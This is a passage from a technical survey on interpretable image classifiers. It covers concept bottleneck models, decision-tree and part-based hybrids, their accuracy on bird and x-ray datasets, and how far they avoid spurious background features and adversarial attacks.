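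f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the concepts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the concepts. As λ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training. At values in between, the CNN can shift its concept predictions slightly when that improves the label prediction.

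A decision tree can serve as the decision stage f in independent or sequential training, because neither sends corrections back through f to the CNN. Joint training by gradient descent does, so it can't use an ordinary tree with hard tests. In their two main experiments, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as f for one task and a small three-layer neural network for the other, rather than a tree.

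In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the linear layer identified birds from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The photographs came from the CUB dataset, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. The small network graded arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The table gives errors on ordinary test images. For birds, the error is the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species. For knees, it is the root mean square error, which measures how far the predicted grades typically are from the radiologists' grades.

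| Model | Bird species | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.441 |
| Standard network that also learns the concepts as a side task | 0.162 | 0.425 |

On the knees, the bottleneck does slightly better than the standard network, though the independent version's lead is within the variation between training runs. The bottleneck models also needed far fewer training x-rays to match the standard network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 6.5 to 6.8 points when the CNN learns only the concepts, and by 2.4 points when joint training lets it adjust them. The network in the last row is a stricter comparison because it had the same concept labels but no bottleneck. It was 3.7 points more accurate than the joint model on birds. So the concept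 labels are useful as extra training material, but restricting the model to them lowers accuracy on this task.

One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that radiologists use these ten concepts to assign an arthritis grade, so the concepts come close to defining the label. Bird species are not defined by the 112 yes-or-no attributes.

Fixing the meanings of the concepts in advance made the concept predictions much more accurate. The bottleneck models got 3.1% to 3.4% of the bird attributes wrong on average. When Koh and colleagues predicted the attributes from weighted sums of an already trained standard network's features, the error was 9.3%.

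### Bird accuracy since 2020

The CUB bird photographs have become the standard test for concept models, and ordinary classifiers still score higher on them. *H3Former* (2025) lists conventional networks from 2020 and 2021 with 89.1% and 88.9% accuracy. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), the reported accuracies of widely used concept models are above 70%.

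Saralajew and colleagues also measured how accurately a classifier can identify species from the concepts alone. Without using a CNN, they trained several decision stages, including a linear classifier, boosted trees and a small neural network, on the attributes that a person had recorded for each photograph. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5% of the species correctly.

That is about half of what the full models achieve, even though the full models have to detect the attributes themselves. The labels help explain the difference. Koh and colleagues found the original annotations noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow is. All photographs of a species then have the same attributes, and a network can recognise the species from any cue and infer the attributes from the species.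 Saralajew and colleagues used the original annotations to prevent this.

They don't treat 37.5% as a ceiling. One crowd worker annotated each photograph and sometimes made mistakes, and a CNN may detect subtle differences that yes-or-no labels can't capture. Even so, a tree that received exactly what the annotators recorded would probably misclassify most of these birds, so a concept model with 75% accuracy must get much of its information elsewhere.

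Accuracy is even lower when explanations are short. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a baseline that detects attributes using a network that matches images to text, without concept labels for training. Its accuracy on the birds peaked at 58.7% but fell to 2.9% when only five concepts could contribute to a decision. The paper attributes the collapse to how the baseline represents concepts, so poor detectors are part of the reason. Five attributes are also very few for separating 200 species, many of which differ only in details.

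### Hard and soft concepts

A designer also has to choose whether concepts reach the decision stage as hard yes-or-no values or as soft probabilities or scores. With soft values, a blurred handle might count as 0.55 and a clear one as 0.98. An ordinary rule such as "open top, flat base and loop handle" needs hard concepts, while a linear layer accepts either. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint models pass on soft scores. The decision stage of their independent model is trained on zeros and ones but receives probabilities when it classifies new images.

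Soft scores preserve the detector's uncertainty, which helps when the evidence is weak, but they can also carry information about the label that is unrelated to the named concept. This is called leakage. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared five designs on the birds and on two collections with labelled object parts. Soft concepts leaked more than hard ones, but models with hard concepts were often less accurate and harder to train. Training is harder because a yes-or-no value gives gradient descent no signal, as with the hard tests in a decision tree.

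*Logic of Hypotheses* offers a way to train with soft values and switch to hard ones later without changing any answer, by combining conditions with Gödel logic. This logic for degrees of truth takes the smallest value for "and", the largest for "or", and one minus the value for "not". If the three mug detectors each output 0.7, the mug rule also gives 0.7, so the conditions and the result all round to "yes". Multiplying the values, a common method, gives 0.34, which rounds to "no". In Gödel logic, rounding the inputs at 0.5 always gives the same result as rounding the output, however long the formula, provided no value is exactly 0.5.

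The method also learns rules from formulas in which an engineer leaves some choices open, such as "open top, flat base and [loop handle or long bar]", where training must pick one of the bracketed options. Each option has a weight between 0 and 1, and the calculation ensures that exactly one weight in each bracket is above 0.5. A minimum or maximum can leave gradient descent stuck on a poor choice, so the program adds random noise to the underlying parameters at every training step. Rounding the weights after training produces an ordinary rule.

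This removes the loss from rounding after training, which was a serious problem for rules extracted from unnamed filters. Hard concepts still discard information, though. Detector outputs of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.51 produce the same answer as 0.51, 0.99 and 0.99, even though the second set is much better evidence for a mug.

### How errors in the parts add up

A rule with several conditions fails if any one of its detectors fails. Suppose the detectors for open top, flat base and loop handle are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on a given mug with probability:

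0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

The rule recognises about 86% of mugs. With ten conditions, it would recognise about 60%. For a three-part rule to recognise 95% of mugs, each detector would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, since a dark photograph may make all three detectors fail at once. Overlapping errors raise the rule's success rate, because the errors then affect fewer pictures. The rule succeeds 95% of the time if the errors always coincide and 85% if they never do, so the figure for independent errors is close to the worst case.

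The designer could loosen the rule and accept any two of the three properties. If the CNN's errors were independent, this would catch more than 99% of mugs. But it would also accept every bowl in which the CNN detected an open top and a flat base.

Adding up evidence from many concepts tolerates errors better than applying a strict rule. Koh and colleagues' independent model got 3.4% of the bird attributes wrong. If those errors were independent, all 112 attributes would be right in only about 2% of photographs, yet the model identified the species correctly 76% of the time. Its errors probably cluster in difficult pictures, and its linear layer can still choose the right species when a few attributes are wrong, provided the rest support it. A tree that tests five or six attributes has fewer correct ones to offset a mistake, so the short decisions that make trees readable also make them more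 sensitive to individual errors.

### Marking out the parts first

Two-stage part models record where a part such as a handle is, while a list of concepts records only that it is present. The first stage is a segmentation network that assigns every pixel to a part or to the background, and the second stage classifies the object from the resulting map.

ROCK, the system that Li and colleagues built to resist adversarial attacks, has a second stage with hand-written rules and no neural network. They call it the judgment block. For each possible category, such as "bird", it works as follows:

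1. Take the network's scores for bird parts only. Mark a pixel as background if the background score is at least as high as all the bird-part scores together, and otherwise assign the pixel to the highest-scoring bird part.
2. For each part, keep the largest connected patch and discard the rest as probable mistakes.
3. Check which pairs of parts touch, and compare them with the list of pairs that should touch in a bird, such as head and torso.
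4. For each pair that passes, add up the network's part scores over all the pixels in the two patches. This gives the pair's confidence, P.
5. Combine the confidences into one score for the category.

The final score is a weighted average:

S = Σ N × P / Σ N

N is the number of times the two parts in a pair touch in the training images. The upper sum covers only the pairs found in the new image, and the lower sum covers every pair on the category's list. Suppose a simplified bird has two pairs on its list, head with torso (800 training images) and torso with wing (200). If only the first pair appears, with a confidence of 500, the score is 800 × 500 / 1,000 = 400. If only the second appears, with the same confidence, the score is 100. A hidden wing lowers the bird's score much less than a hidden head does. The classifier chooses the category with the highest score.

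A design like this can require a handle to be attached to the cup, which NeSyFOLD's rules could not do. The segmentation network learns only from outlines of parts, not from object labels, and gradients can't pass back to it from the judgment block, so training never changes a part detector to improve the final answer.

However, the part labels in ROCK already contain the category. Categories share no parts, so a bird's head and a dog's head have different labels. To label a patch "bird head", the network has to distinguish birds from dogs, which is much of the job intended for the rules in the proposal. A detector that recognized handles on both mugs and saucepans would leave more for the second stage to decide.

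Part outlines are also scarce. Li and colleagues knew of only two datasets with them for a general range of objects, and they had to drop some categories with unsuitable parts, such as cars labelled only by a side mirror. They experimented on three collections: faces and bodies, ten everyday categories from people to aeroplanes, and 125 categories from ImageNet.

The second stage can also learn its rules from very few images if the detector already exists. *Augmenting Neural Nets with Symbolic Synthesis* (Murali and Madhusudan, 2019) applies this to whole scenes. Each puzzle is to find which of a few candidate images shares something with all of a few example images. A ready-made CNN detector lists the objects and their positions. A logic solver then searches for the shortest formula that is true of every example and exactly one candidate, such as "there are two different cats on the same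 couch".

Murali and Madhusudan restricted statements that something is absent, because a detector often misses objects. The same caution applies to rules such as "bathroom if there is no bed". They made 380 puzzles from 19 target ideas. For "all cats are on sofas", the solver found an acceptable formula in 15 of 20 puzzles, but one of the most common formulas was that every object has another object below it or to its left, which separated the pictures in those puzzles without referring to cats or sofas. With so few examples, a short formula that fits is easy to find, but it may not be the one a person had in mind.

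### Logic first, then a tree

The system in *Integrating Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Inductive Learning With Deep Learning* (Riley and Sridharan, 2019) comes very close to the full proposal. It uses CNNs to detect properties, then classifies the image with hand-written logic where it can and with a decision tree otherwise. Riley and Sridharan wanted a system that could learn from few images and explain its answers.

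Each property had its own small CNN, which started with one convolutional layer and gained more until accuracy stopped improving or passed a threshold such as 90%. The outputs went to a set of rules written in Answer Set Prolog, a logic programming language. The language can represent statements that are usually true, such as "two blocks of the same size make a stable stack", and withdraw the conclusion when an exception turns up. If no rule covered the combination of properties, a decision tree classified the image. The tree was trained only on images that the rules had failed to classify, so it had a smaller problem to solve.

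Riley and Sridharan tested their system on two classification tasks. The first was to predict whether a simulated stack of blocks would stand, using 2,500 images and four properties: the number of blocks, whether the stack leans, whether its base is narrow, and whether any block is badly off centre. The second was to recognise 62 kinds of Belgian traffic sign in about 7,000 real images, using seven properties that included the sign's shape, main colour, border colour and central symbol. One rule classifies a red octagon with the word "stop" as a stop sign.

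The comparison system also used neural networks for the final decision. *The advantages of non-monotonic logic in modular architectures* (Riley, 2019), a thesis on the same system, used training sets of 100 to 4,000 images and another 500 images for testing. On traffic signs, the hybrid was always at least as accurate as the purely neural system, and its advantage was clearest with little training data. On the blocks, the neural system was at least as accurate as the hybrid even with small training sets, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. In both tasks, the hybrid was much better at answering questions such as "what is making this structure unstable?"

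The traffic signs suit the method unusually well because an authority designed them to differ in shape, colour and symbol, so an engineer only has to write down rules that already exist. For the blocks, the four listed properties are too coarse to predict stability reliably, because two stacks can share all four while a small shift in one block makes only one of them fall. In a tree that Riley prints, one leaf contains short, upright stacks with wide bases, 94% of which are stable. For stacks of five blocks, every leaf predicts "unstable", but only 53% to 59% of the stacks in those leaves are unstable. The purely neural system could use the exact positions of the blocks, which the four properties leave out.

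Another weakness is that the tree can classify an object correctly without using the part that defines it, as a traffic sign in the same thesis shows. The CNNs correctly detected a white triangle with a red border and a bumpy-road symbol. No hand-written rule applied, so the tree classified the sign, and it did so correctly by testing only whether the main colour was white. Bumpy-road signs happened to be the only white signs the rules didn't cover. The symbol was also available to the tree, but colour separated the remaining training images just as well.

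Riley and Sridharan then used such trees to write new rules. Their program looks for paths through the tree that cover enough training images, for example a tenth of them, and lead to only one label. It turns each path into a candidate rule, removes conditions that make no difference, and rejects the rule if it misclassifies a further sample of training images. For instance, if two paths lead to the label "unstable" for a leaning stack of three blocks, one for wide bases and one for narrow, they become one rule with no condition on the base. When the researchers deleted a quarter of the traffic-sign rules, the program recovered enough of them to make classification significantly more accurate. But the check uses the training images, so it can't reject a rule like "white means bumpy road" if the coincidence holds in all of them.

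They also tried having the program skip the logic and use the tree whenever any CNN's prediction of its property was uncertain. This made no significant difference, which they attributed to the CNNs usually being right. The result may not hold for everyday photographs, where parts are harder to detect than the border colour of a sign.

### Learning the tree and its detectors together

All these designs need people to label the parts or properties. *Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* (Möller, Norlander and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a method that learns the tree and the detectors from the final labels alone. A test in the tree can be a fact from a table, a neural network that examines an image and returns a probability, or a rule that combines network outputs. For example, a rule might use a network to read the numbers on two playing cards and then check whether the first is lower.

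As in a Neural-Backed Decision Tree, every branch contributes to the answer, here as a sum over the leaves:

P(class | example) = Σ P(class | leaf) × P(leaf | example)

The learning algorithm, NeuID3, builds the tree from the top. At each new node, it does the following:

1. Train every neural test that is still available to separate the two classes among the examples that reach the node. An example counts in proportion to its probability of arriving there, and the rarer class gets extra weight.
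2. Score every test, neural or not, by its information gain, which measures how much less mixed the classes are after the split.
3. Put the best test in the node and remove it from the list.
4. Repeat on both branches, leaving out examples that are very unlikely to arrive, until the tree reaches its maximum depth or no test improves the score.

The information gain is:

gain = H(node) − P(yes) × H(yes branch) − P(no) × H(no branch)

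H is the entropy, which is 0 when all examples belong to one class and 1 when the two classes are evenly mixed. A test that perfectly separates two evenly mixed classes has a gain of 1.

Möller and colleagues tested this on 15 standard data tables, converted to yes-or-no columns. In one version, they replaced every 1 and 0 with a picture of the handwritten digit. Neither the tree nor a neural network learned much from five of the tables. On the other ten, the network was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the tree when both received plain numbers. With pictures, the tree's accuracy fell by only about 2 points, according to the paper, while the network's fell by about 40, to near or below the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. On a table of mushrooms, for example, the tree scored 94% and the network 51%.

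The tree's advantage is partly due to a weak baseline, since the network failed to learn at all. But the tree's structure also helps, because it can select one useful picture and ignore the others, while the network has to learn from all of them at once. The tree also did better at inferring hidden rules about pairs of playing cards from 1,000 examples.

Each property came as its own small picture, which is the important simplification for object recognition. A photograph of a mug isn't already divided into handle, rim and base, so using one would require either a segmentation network or tests that each examine the whole scene. The first step also trains each test on the class label, so a test is rewarded for using anything in its picture that separates the classes, whether or not it matches the name an engineer planned for the test.

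Retraining every remaining test at every node is also slow. The tree took 23 minutes to train on the version of a wine table with pictures, while the neural network took 56 seconds on the same computer. On the version of a skin disease table with pictures, the tree took 118 minutes and the network took 150 seconds.

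## Do these hybrids rely less on spurious features?

Supporters of the proposal expect a handle detector to rely less on the desk in the background than a mug classifier does, even though both are networks trained on photographs. Their usual reason is that handles also appear on objects that people keep in other places, so a desk is weaker evidence of a handle than of a mug.

### Why sharing a part can help

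Suppose a training set contains 100 mugs, 95 of them on desks, and 100 bowls, 5 of them on desks. A classifier that labels an image "mug" if it detects a desk and "bowl" otherwise, regardless of the object, gets 95 mugs and 95 bowls right, an accuracy of 95%.

We can now add 100 saucepans and 100 suitcases, which have handles, and 100 plates and 100 vases, which don't. Five of each new kind are on desks. A detector that outputs "handle" whenever it finds a desk is right about only 105 of the 300 objects with handles (95 mugs, 5 saucepans and 5 suitcases) and 285 of the 300 without. Its overall accuracy is 390 out of 600, or 65%.

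The drop from 95% to 65% matters because the desk competes with other cues during training. Suppose the handle itself gives the right answer 90% of the time, since some handles are hidden or blurred. The desk is then a better predictor than the handle when there are only mugs and bowls, but 25 points worse when there are all six kinds of object.

The desk is still informative, because 105 of the 120 photographs with a desk also show something with a handle. A network adds up evidence instead of relying on a single rule, so it will probably still count a desk slightly in favour of a handle. That could be enough for the classifier to label a blurred bowl on a desk as a mug.

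The advantage disappears if everything with a handle is usually on a desk, perhaps because one person photographed it all in one office. It also disappears if each kind of object has its own usual place. Suppose 95% of the mugs are on desks, 95% of the saucepans are on stoves and 95% of the suitcases are in halls, while only 5% of the bowls, plates and vases are in any of those places. No single place predicts a handle well, but "desk or stove or hall" is right 95% of the time. A network can learn this simply by giving all three places a positive weight.

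| Training photographs | Background cue | Right, with handle | Right, without handle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs and bowls only | desk | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| Six kinds, only mugs usually on desks | desk | 105 of 300 | 285 of 300 | 65% |
| Six kinds, everything with a handle usually on desks | desk | 285 of 300 | 285 of 300 | 95% |
| Six kinds, each kind with a handle in its own place | desk, stove or hall | 285 of 300 | 285 of 300 | 95% |

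Photographs of real homes probably resemble the last row more than the second, since most objects have a usual place. The calculation also does not include the tree. Any gain comes from the variety of photographs used to train the handle detector, and it would be just as large if a linear layer made the final decision.

### Birds that change places

Koh and colleagues tested the argument on a dataset called TravelingBirds, which they made by cutting each bird out of its photograph in the CUB collection and pasting it onto a picture of a place. During training, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen kind of place, so a black-billed cuckoo might always appear on a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the pairs, so the cuckoo might appear in a coffee shop instead. A classifier that recognised only places would get nearly every test picture wrong, because each place was now paired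 with a different species.

The table compares the results with those on the ordinary bird photographs. All figures are error rates, and the last two columns give the average error on the 112 attributes.

| Model | Species, ordinary | Species, TravelingBirds | Attributes, ordinary | Attributes, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
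| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

The standard network was the most accurate of the four on ordinary photographs and the least accurate on TravelingBirds. Its error rose by 45 percentage points, compared with 24 to 28 for the bottlenecks. Some of each increase may come from the pasting itself, but all four models were tested on pasted images.

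Koh and colleagues explain the difference with the same reasoning as the handle calculation. Many species share each attribute, so birds with black wings appear against many kinds of background, and no single kind predicts black wings well.

TravelingBirds nevertheless belongs in the last row of the table of mugs and suitcases, because every species has its own place. All birds of a species also have the same attribute labels, so the place determines all 112 labels in the training pictures. In principle, a detector could learn "black wings" perfectly as a list of places. The detectors probably didn't fully do so because the list is long. If 40 species have black wings, the detector has to learn 40 kinds of place, while black wings look much the same on each bird. The kitchen example has only three places, so the list is no harder to learn than the handle.

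The bottlenecks still misclassified nearly half of the birds. The number of attributes they got wrong per picture roughly doubled, from about 4 to about 8, so the detectors were relying partly on the background. Even a low attribute error would not prove that the wing detector relies on the wing.

Koh and colleagues' results for TravelingBirds also leave out a useful control, the network that learned the attributes as a side task without a bottleneck. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the bottleneck helped or whether the attribute labels would have been enough without it.

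Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The result depends on the concepts and on how the background changes. For example, "swims" would be a poor concept for birds, because a detector would have little but water to learn it from.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested models on telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. Colour, the spurious feature, matched the correct answer during training, and the test reversed the colours. Every concept model failed, including the paper's own, which arranges its concepts by cause and effect. The networks that detected the concepts had learned the artificial correlation.

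The researchers then replaced the predicted digit with the correct one. The paper's own model now reached about 90% accuracy and improved more than any other, because its decision stage kept colour separate from the choice between odd and even. The other models had learned to link colour to the answer in the decision stage as well. This separation therefore helped, but only after the detector's output had been corrected by hand.

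### Waterbirds and the worst group

TravelingBirds is an extreme test because its training pictures contain no exceptions. Most research on spurious features uses a milder dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it from the same bird photographs in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It has only two classes: waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards) and landbirds (all other species). The backgrounds show either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests).

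In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures of birds on their less usual background to measure accuracy on them.

Average accuracy barely reflects the problem because the unusual pictures are rare in training and, usually, in use. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier gets wrong most often. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the normal way, and it scored 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst group. Guessing between the two classes would score about 50%.

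Even so, it had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A network this large can memorise 56 exceptions without learning what they have in common. Sagawa and colleagues got better results by training the network to reduce its error on the worst group instead of its average error. At the usual settings, worst-group accuracy was 76.9%, because the network could still memorise the exceptions. When they stopped training after one pass through the pictures, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0%.

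### Is the fault in the features or in the decision?

The proposal replaces the decision stage and keeps the CNN, so it matters which of the two causes the reliance on spurious features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated the two in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network twice, once on birds with backgrounds and once on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

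| Training pictures | Test with backgrounds | Test on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind of bird on its usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All on the usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any exceptions and misclassified most of the birds in its worst group. Yet when the background was plain grey, it recognised them almost as well as a network trained only on birds. It had therefore learned the features it needed, but the background had outweighed them.

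The last row shows that training a part detector on cut-out parts doesn't necessarily fix it. That network had never seen a water or forest background, so it couldn't have learned to associate one with a kind of bird, but its score still dropped to 75.2% when backgrounds appeared.

Kirichenko and colleagues then repaired the decision stage on its own, with a method called deep feature reweighting:

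1. Train the network on all the skewed pictures in the usual way.
2. Throw away its last linear layer and freeze everything else.
3. Collect a small set of other pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background are equally common.
4. Fit a new linear layer to the features of those pictures, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They repeated the last step on ten random balanced selections and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about as high as with the best methods that retrain the whole network. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. A loss like this is expected because the background indicates the correct class for 95% of the birds in the training proportions.

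This partly supports the proposal, because it shows that a new decision stage can remove most of the damage while the CNN stays unchanged. But the new stage was another linear layer, and the improvement came from the balanced pictures. A tree fitted to the same balanced features might also do well. If the tree is fitted to the original training pictures, as is usual in hybrids that replace a network's last layers, the water is as useful to the tree as it was to the linear layer. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reusing the network's own training pictures for the new layer worked much less well than using new ones.

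A concept bottleneck model can also rely on spurious concepts. On Waterbirds, models with both bird and background concepts relied on the background ones, according to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026).

### How far retraining the last layer goes

For a time, retraining the last layer seemed to help even when the new pictures were as skewed as the old ones. If so, training any new decision stage might have reduced a hybrid's reliance on spurious features. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the improvement was a side effect of how networks squeeze the features of their training pictures together, but their measurements didn't support this.

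They then varied the balance of the training pictures and of the new pictures separately, from 1 unusual picture for every 20 common ones up to equal numbers, while keeping the amount of data the same. A new last layer beat the original network by a clear margin only when the new pictures were better balanced than the training pictures, and it did worse when they were less balanced. The earlier gains on Waterbirds came without balancing by background because researchers had taken the new pictures from the validation set, which has far more waterbirds on land than the training set does.

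So a designer who wants this benefit has to know which background is misleading, or at least find pictures where it misleads. A method in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* may be a partial exception. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) found that linear classifiers favour features that vary a lot, and that rescaling the features makes the classifiers less dependent on spurious ones without any information about backgrounds.

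The preference comes from the standard penalty on large weights. If the features are described as a set of uncorrelated directions of variation, the penalty is proportional to:

Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

Here vₖ is how strongly direction k affects the answer, and λₖ is the variance of the training pictures along that direction. Suppose the background has a variance of 25 and the bird's shape has a variance of 1. For the same influence on the answer, the background's penalty is 25 times smaller, because its larger values need a smaller weight. Backgrounds often fill most of a picture and may well produce such large signals. Whitening rescales every direction to a variance of 1 and removes correlations between features, so the same influence carries the same penalty in every direction.

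Holstege and colleagues tried this on 1,000 artificial examples in which a spurious feature, five times the size of the real one, matched the label 90% of the time. The examples also had many pure noise features. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only half the time. With whitening, the classifier was almost perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and still much better than the ordinary classifier when there were more. Whitening also improved results on the standard benchmarks.

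A support vector machine finds the widest margin between two classes, and Holstege and colleagues show mathematically that the widest-margin classifier has this preference for large signals. A tree that tests one feature at a time does not, because multiplying a column by five moves the best threshold by the same factor and leaves the split unchanged. This gives ordinary trees a small advantage over support vector machines and sparse oblique trees, both of which penalise large weights. However, an ordinary tree will still split on the water column if that column separates the training birds best.

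The features themselves can also contain too little information about the object. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a second image in the bottom half, which always determined the label. When the digit also predicted the label perfectly in training, the network ignored the bottom half and misclassified every picture whose digit didn't match the label. After this training, a new last layer could still use the features to classify the bottom half if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It couldn't do so reliably for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart, because the features contained too little information about them.

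Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result when they tested texture. CNNs often go by an object's texture where people go by its shape. On pictures in which the two conflict, a normal ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. A handle is defined mostly by its shape, so a designer who leaves the CNN unchanged gives up much of this improvement.

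Some of the missing information may still be present in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A tree could easily be trained the same way, since its columns can come from any layer, but the table would be much larger.

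### Copying a network copies its shortcuts

Several of the hybrids described so far learn from a trained network's answers instead of the correct labels, so they are judged by their fidelity to the network. High fidelity is useful for explaining the network, but it is a problem when the goal is to avoid spurious features, because the hybrid can copy any reliance the network has on them.

The network got 60% of its worst group right on Waterbirds. If a tree agrees with it on 95% of those pictures, the tree's accuracy on the group must be between 55% and 65%, because there are only two possible answers and each disagreement turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. A tree that copied the network perfectly would score 60%, and its rules might look quite sensible.

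Switching to the correct labels wouldn't help here, because Sagawa and colleagues' network labelled every training picture correctly. A network and its sparse oblique tree both classified the same bag as a sneaker, which is a small example of a mistake passing from one to the other.

Concept bottlenecks can inherit shortcuts too. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build a bottleneck without concept labels, by selecting from a large pool of patterns that a second network has found in the features. Each round, the method finds the images where the bottleneck's output differs most from that of a "teacher" network, identifies the regions that only the teacher uses, and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference. On most of six image datasets, the resulting bottleneck matched the teacher's accuracy with far fewer concepts than comparable methods used.

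If the teacher recognises mugs by their desks, this procedure will sooner or later add a pattern for desks, because the teacher and the bottleneck disagree where desks matter. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck reproduces a teacher's shortcut. The final classifier learns from correct labels, but it uses the same training pictures, in which the desk is a good predictor. Stammer and colleagues argue that people can check a few dozen concepts for such shortcuts more easily than thousands. This is plausible, but people still have to do the checking.

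### Do parts make a classifier harder to fool?

Researchers have tested part-based models against adversarial attacks more often than against changed backgrounds. ROCK, the system that marks out parts and checks which ones touch, was built to resist such attacks. Li and colleagues first tested it with transferred attacks. They altered images to fool one network, then showed the same images to ROCK and to other networks that judge the object as a whole.

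ROCK did better every time, but its lead varied widely. It led by more than 20 points on the set of 125 categories when the images were made to fool a ResNet-50. When they were made to fool a third whole-object network, ROCK's accuracy was 21.5%, compared with 13.4% and 17.0% for the other two. Under a simpler attack that changes the image in a single step, ROCK led the better of the two by one point.

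Transferred attacks are fairly weak because they aren't designed against the system being tested. A stronger attack calculates how each pixel affects the system's own error (the gradient) and changes the pixels accordingly. The attacker can't calculate this gradient through ROCK's judgment block, and a system of this kind may resist the attack only for that reason. Li and colleagues designed five attacks to get around this problem and report that ROCK remained more robust than whole-object networks.

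Two of ROCK's creators have since become more cautious. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that the steps that block the calculation could have led to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness. They add that ROCK and a similar line of work had only small, convenient datasets to work with. In the similar work, *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin and colleagues tested models that mark out the parts and then pass them to a very small neural classifier, using 11 broad categories.

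PartImageNet++ went beyond such small tests by comparing three designs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For the part labels, 50 annotators outlined parts in 100 images from nearly every class, which took about 8,000 hours. A segmentation network trained on these outlines then labelled the parts in the remaining images. All three designs used adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set.

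| Design | Ordinary images | Under attack | Under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-object network | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Parts first, then a classifier | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| Parts as a side task in training only | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

The design in the second row is closest to the proposal. It gained 0.6 points under attack by deciding from parts, but each figure has a margin of error of up to half a point, so the gain is uncertain. The third design did at least as well with less than half as many parameters. It learns to outline parts during training, then drops the layers that outline them and classifies the object as a whole.

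The third design also beat ROCK on ROCK's own 125 categories, scoring 70.0% against 54.5% on ordinary images and 42.3% against 34.2% under attack. This comparison calls for caution because the third design had different and more plentiful training data. In the reported tests, it also coped better than a network without part labels with sketches and with nearly all kinds of noise, blur and bad weather. Again, these results support teaching a network about parts, but they are little evidence for making the decision depend on them.

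### Damaged images

Concept bottlenecks do not seem to handle damaged images especially well. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tested three of them in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026). All three take features from the same frozen CLIP image network and classify with a linear layer. Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM score each image against concepts described in words, while DCBM compares it with groups of similar image fragments.

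The researchers damaged the images in ten ways, including noise, fog, blur, dead pixels and missing patches, at five levels of severity. They also trained an ordinary linear layer on the same features with no concepts in between. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on images with medium damage.

| Decision stage | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged | Birds, clean | Birds, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
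| Linear layer without concepts | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |

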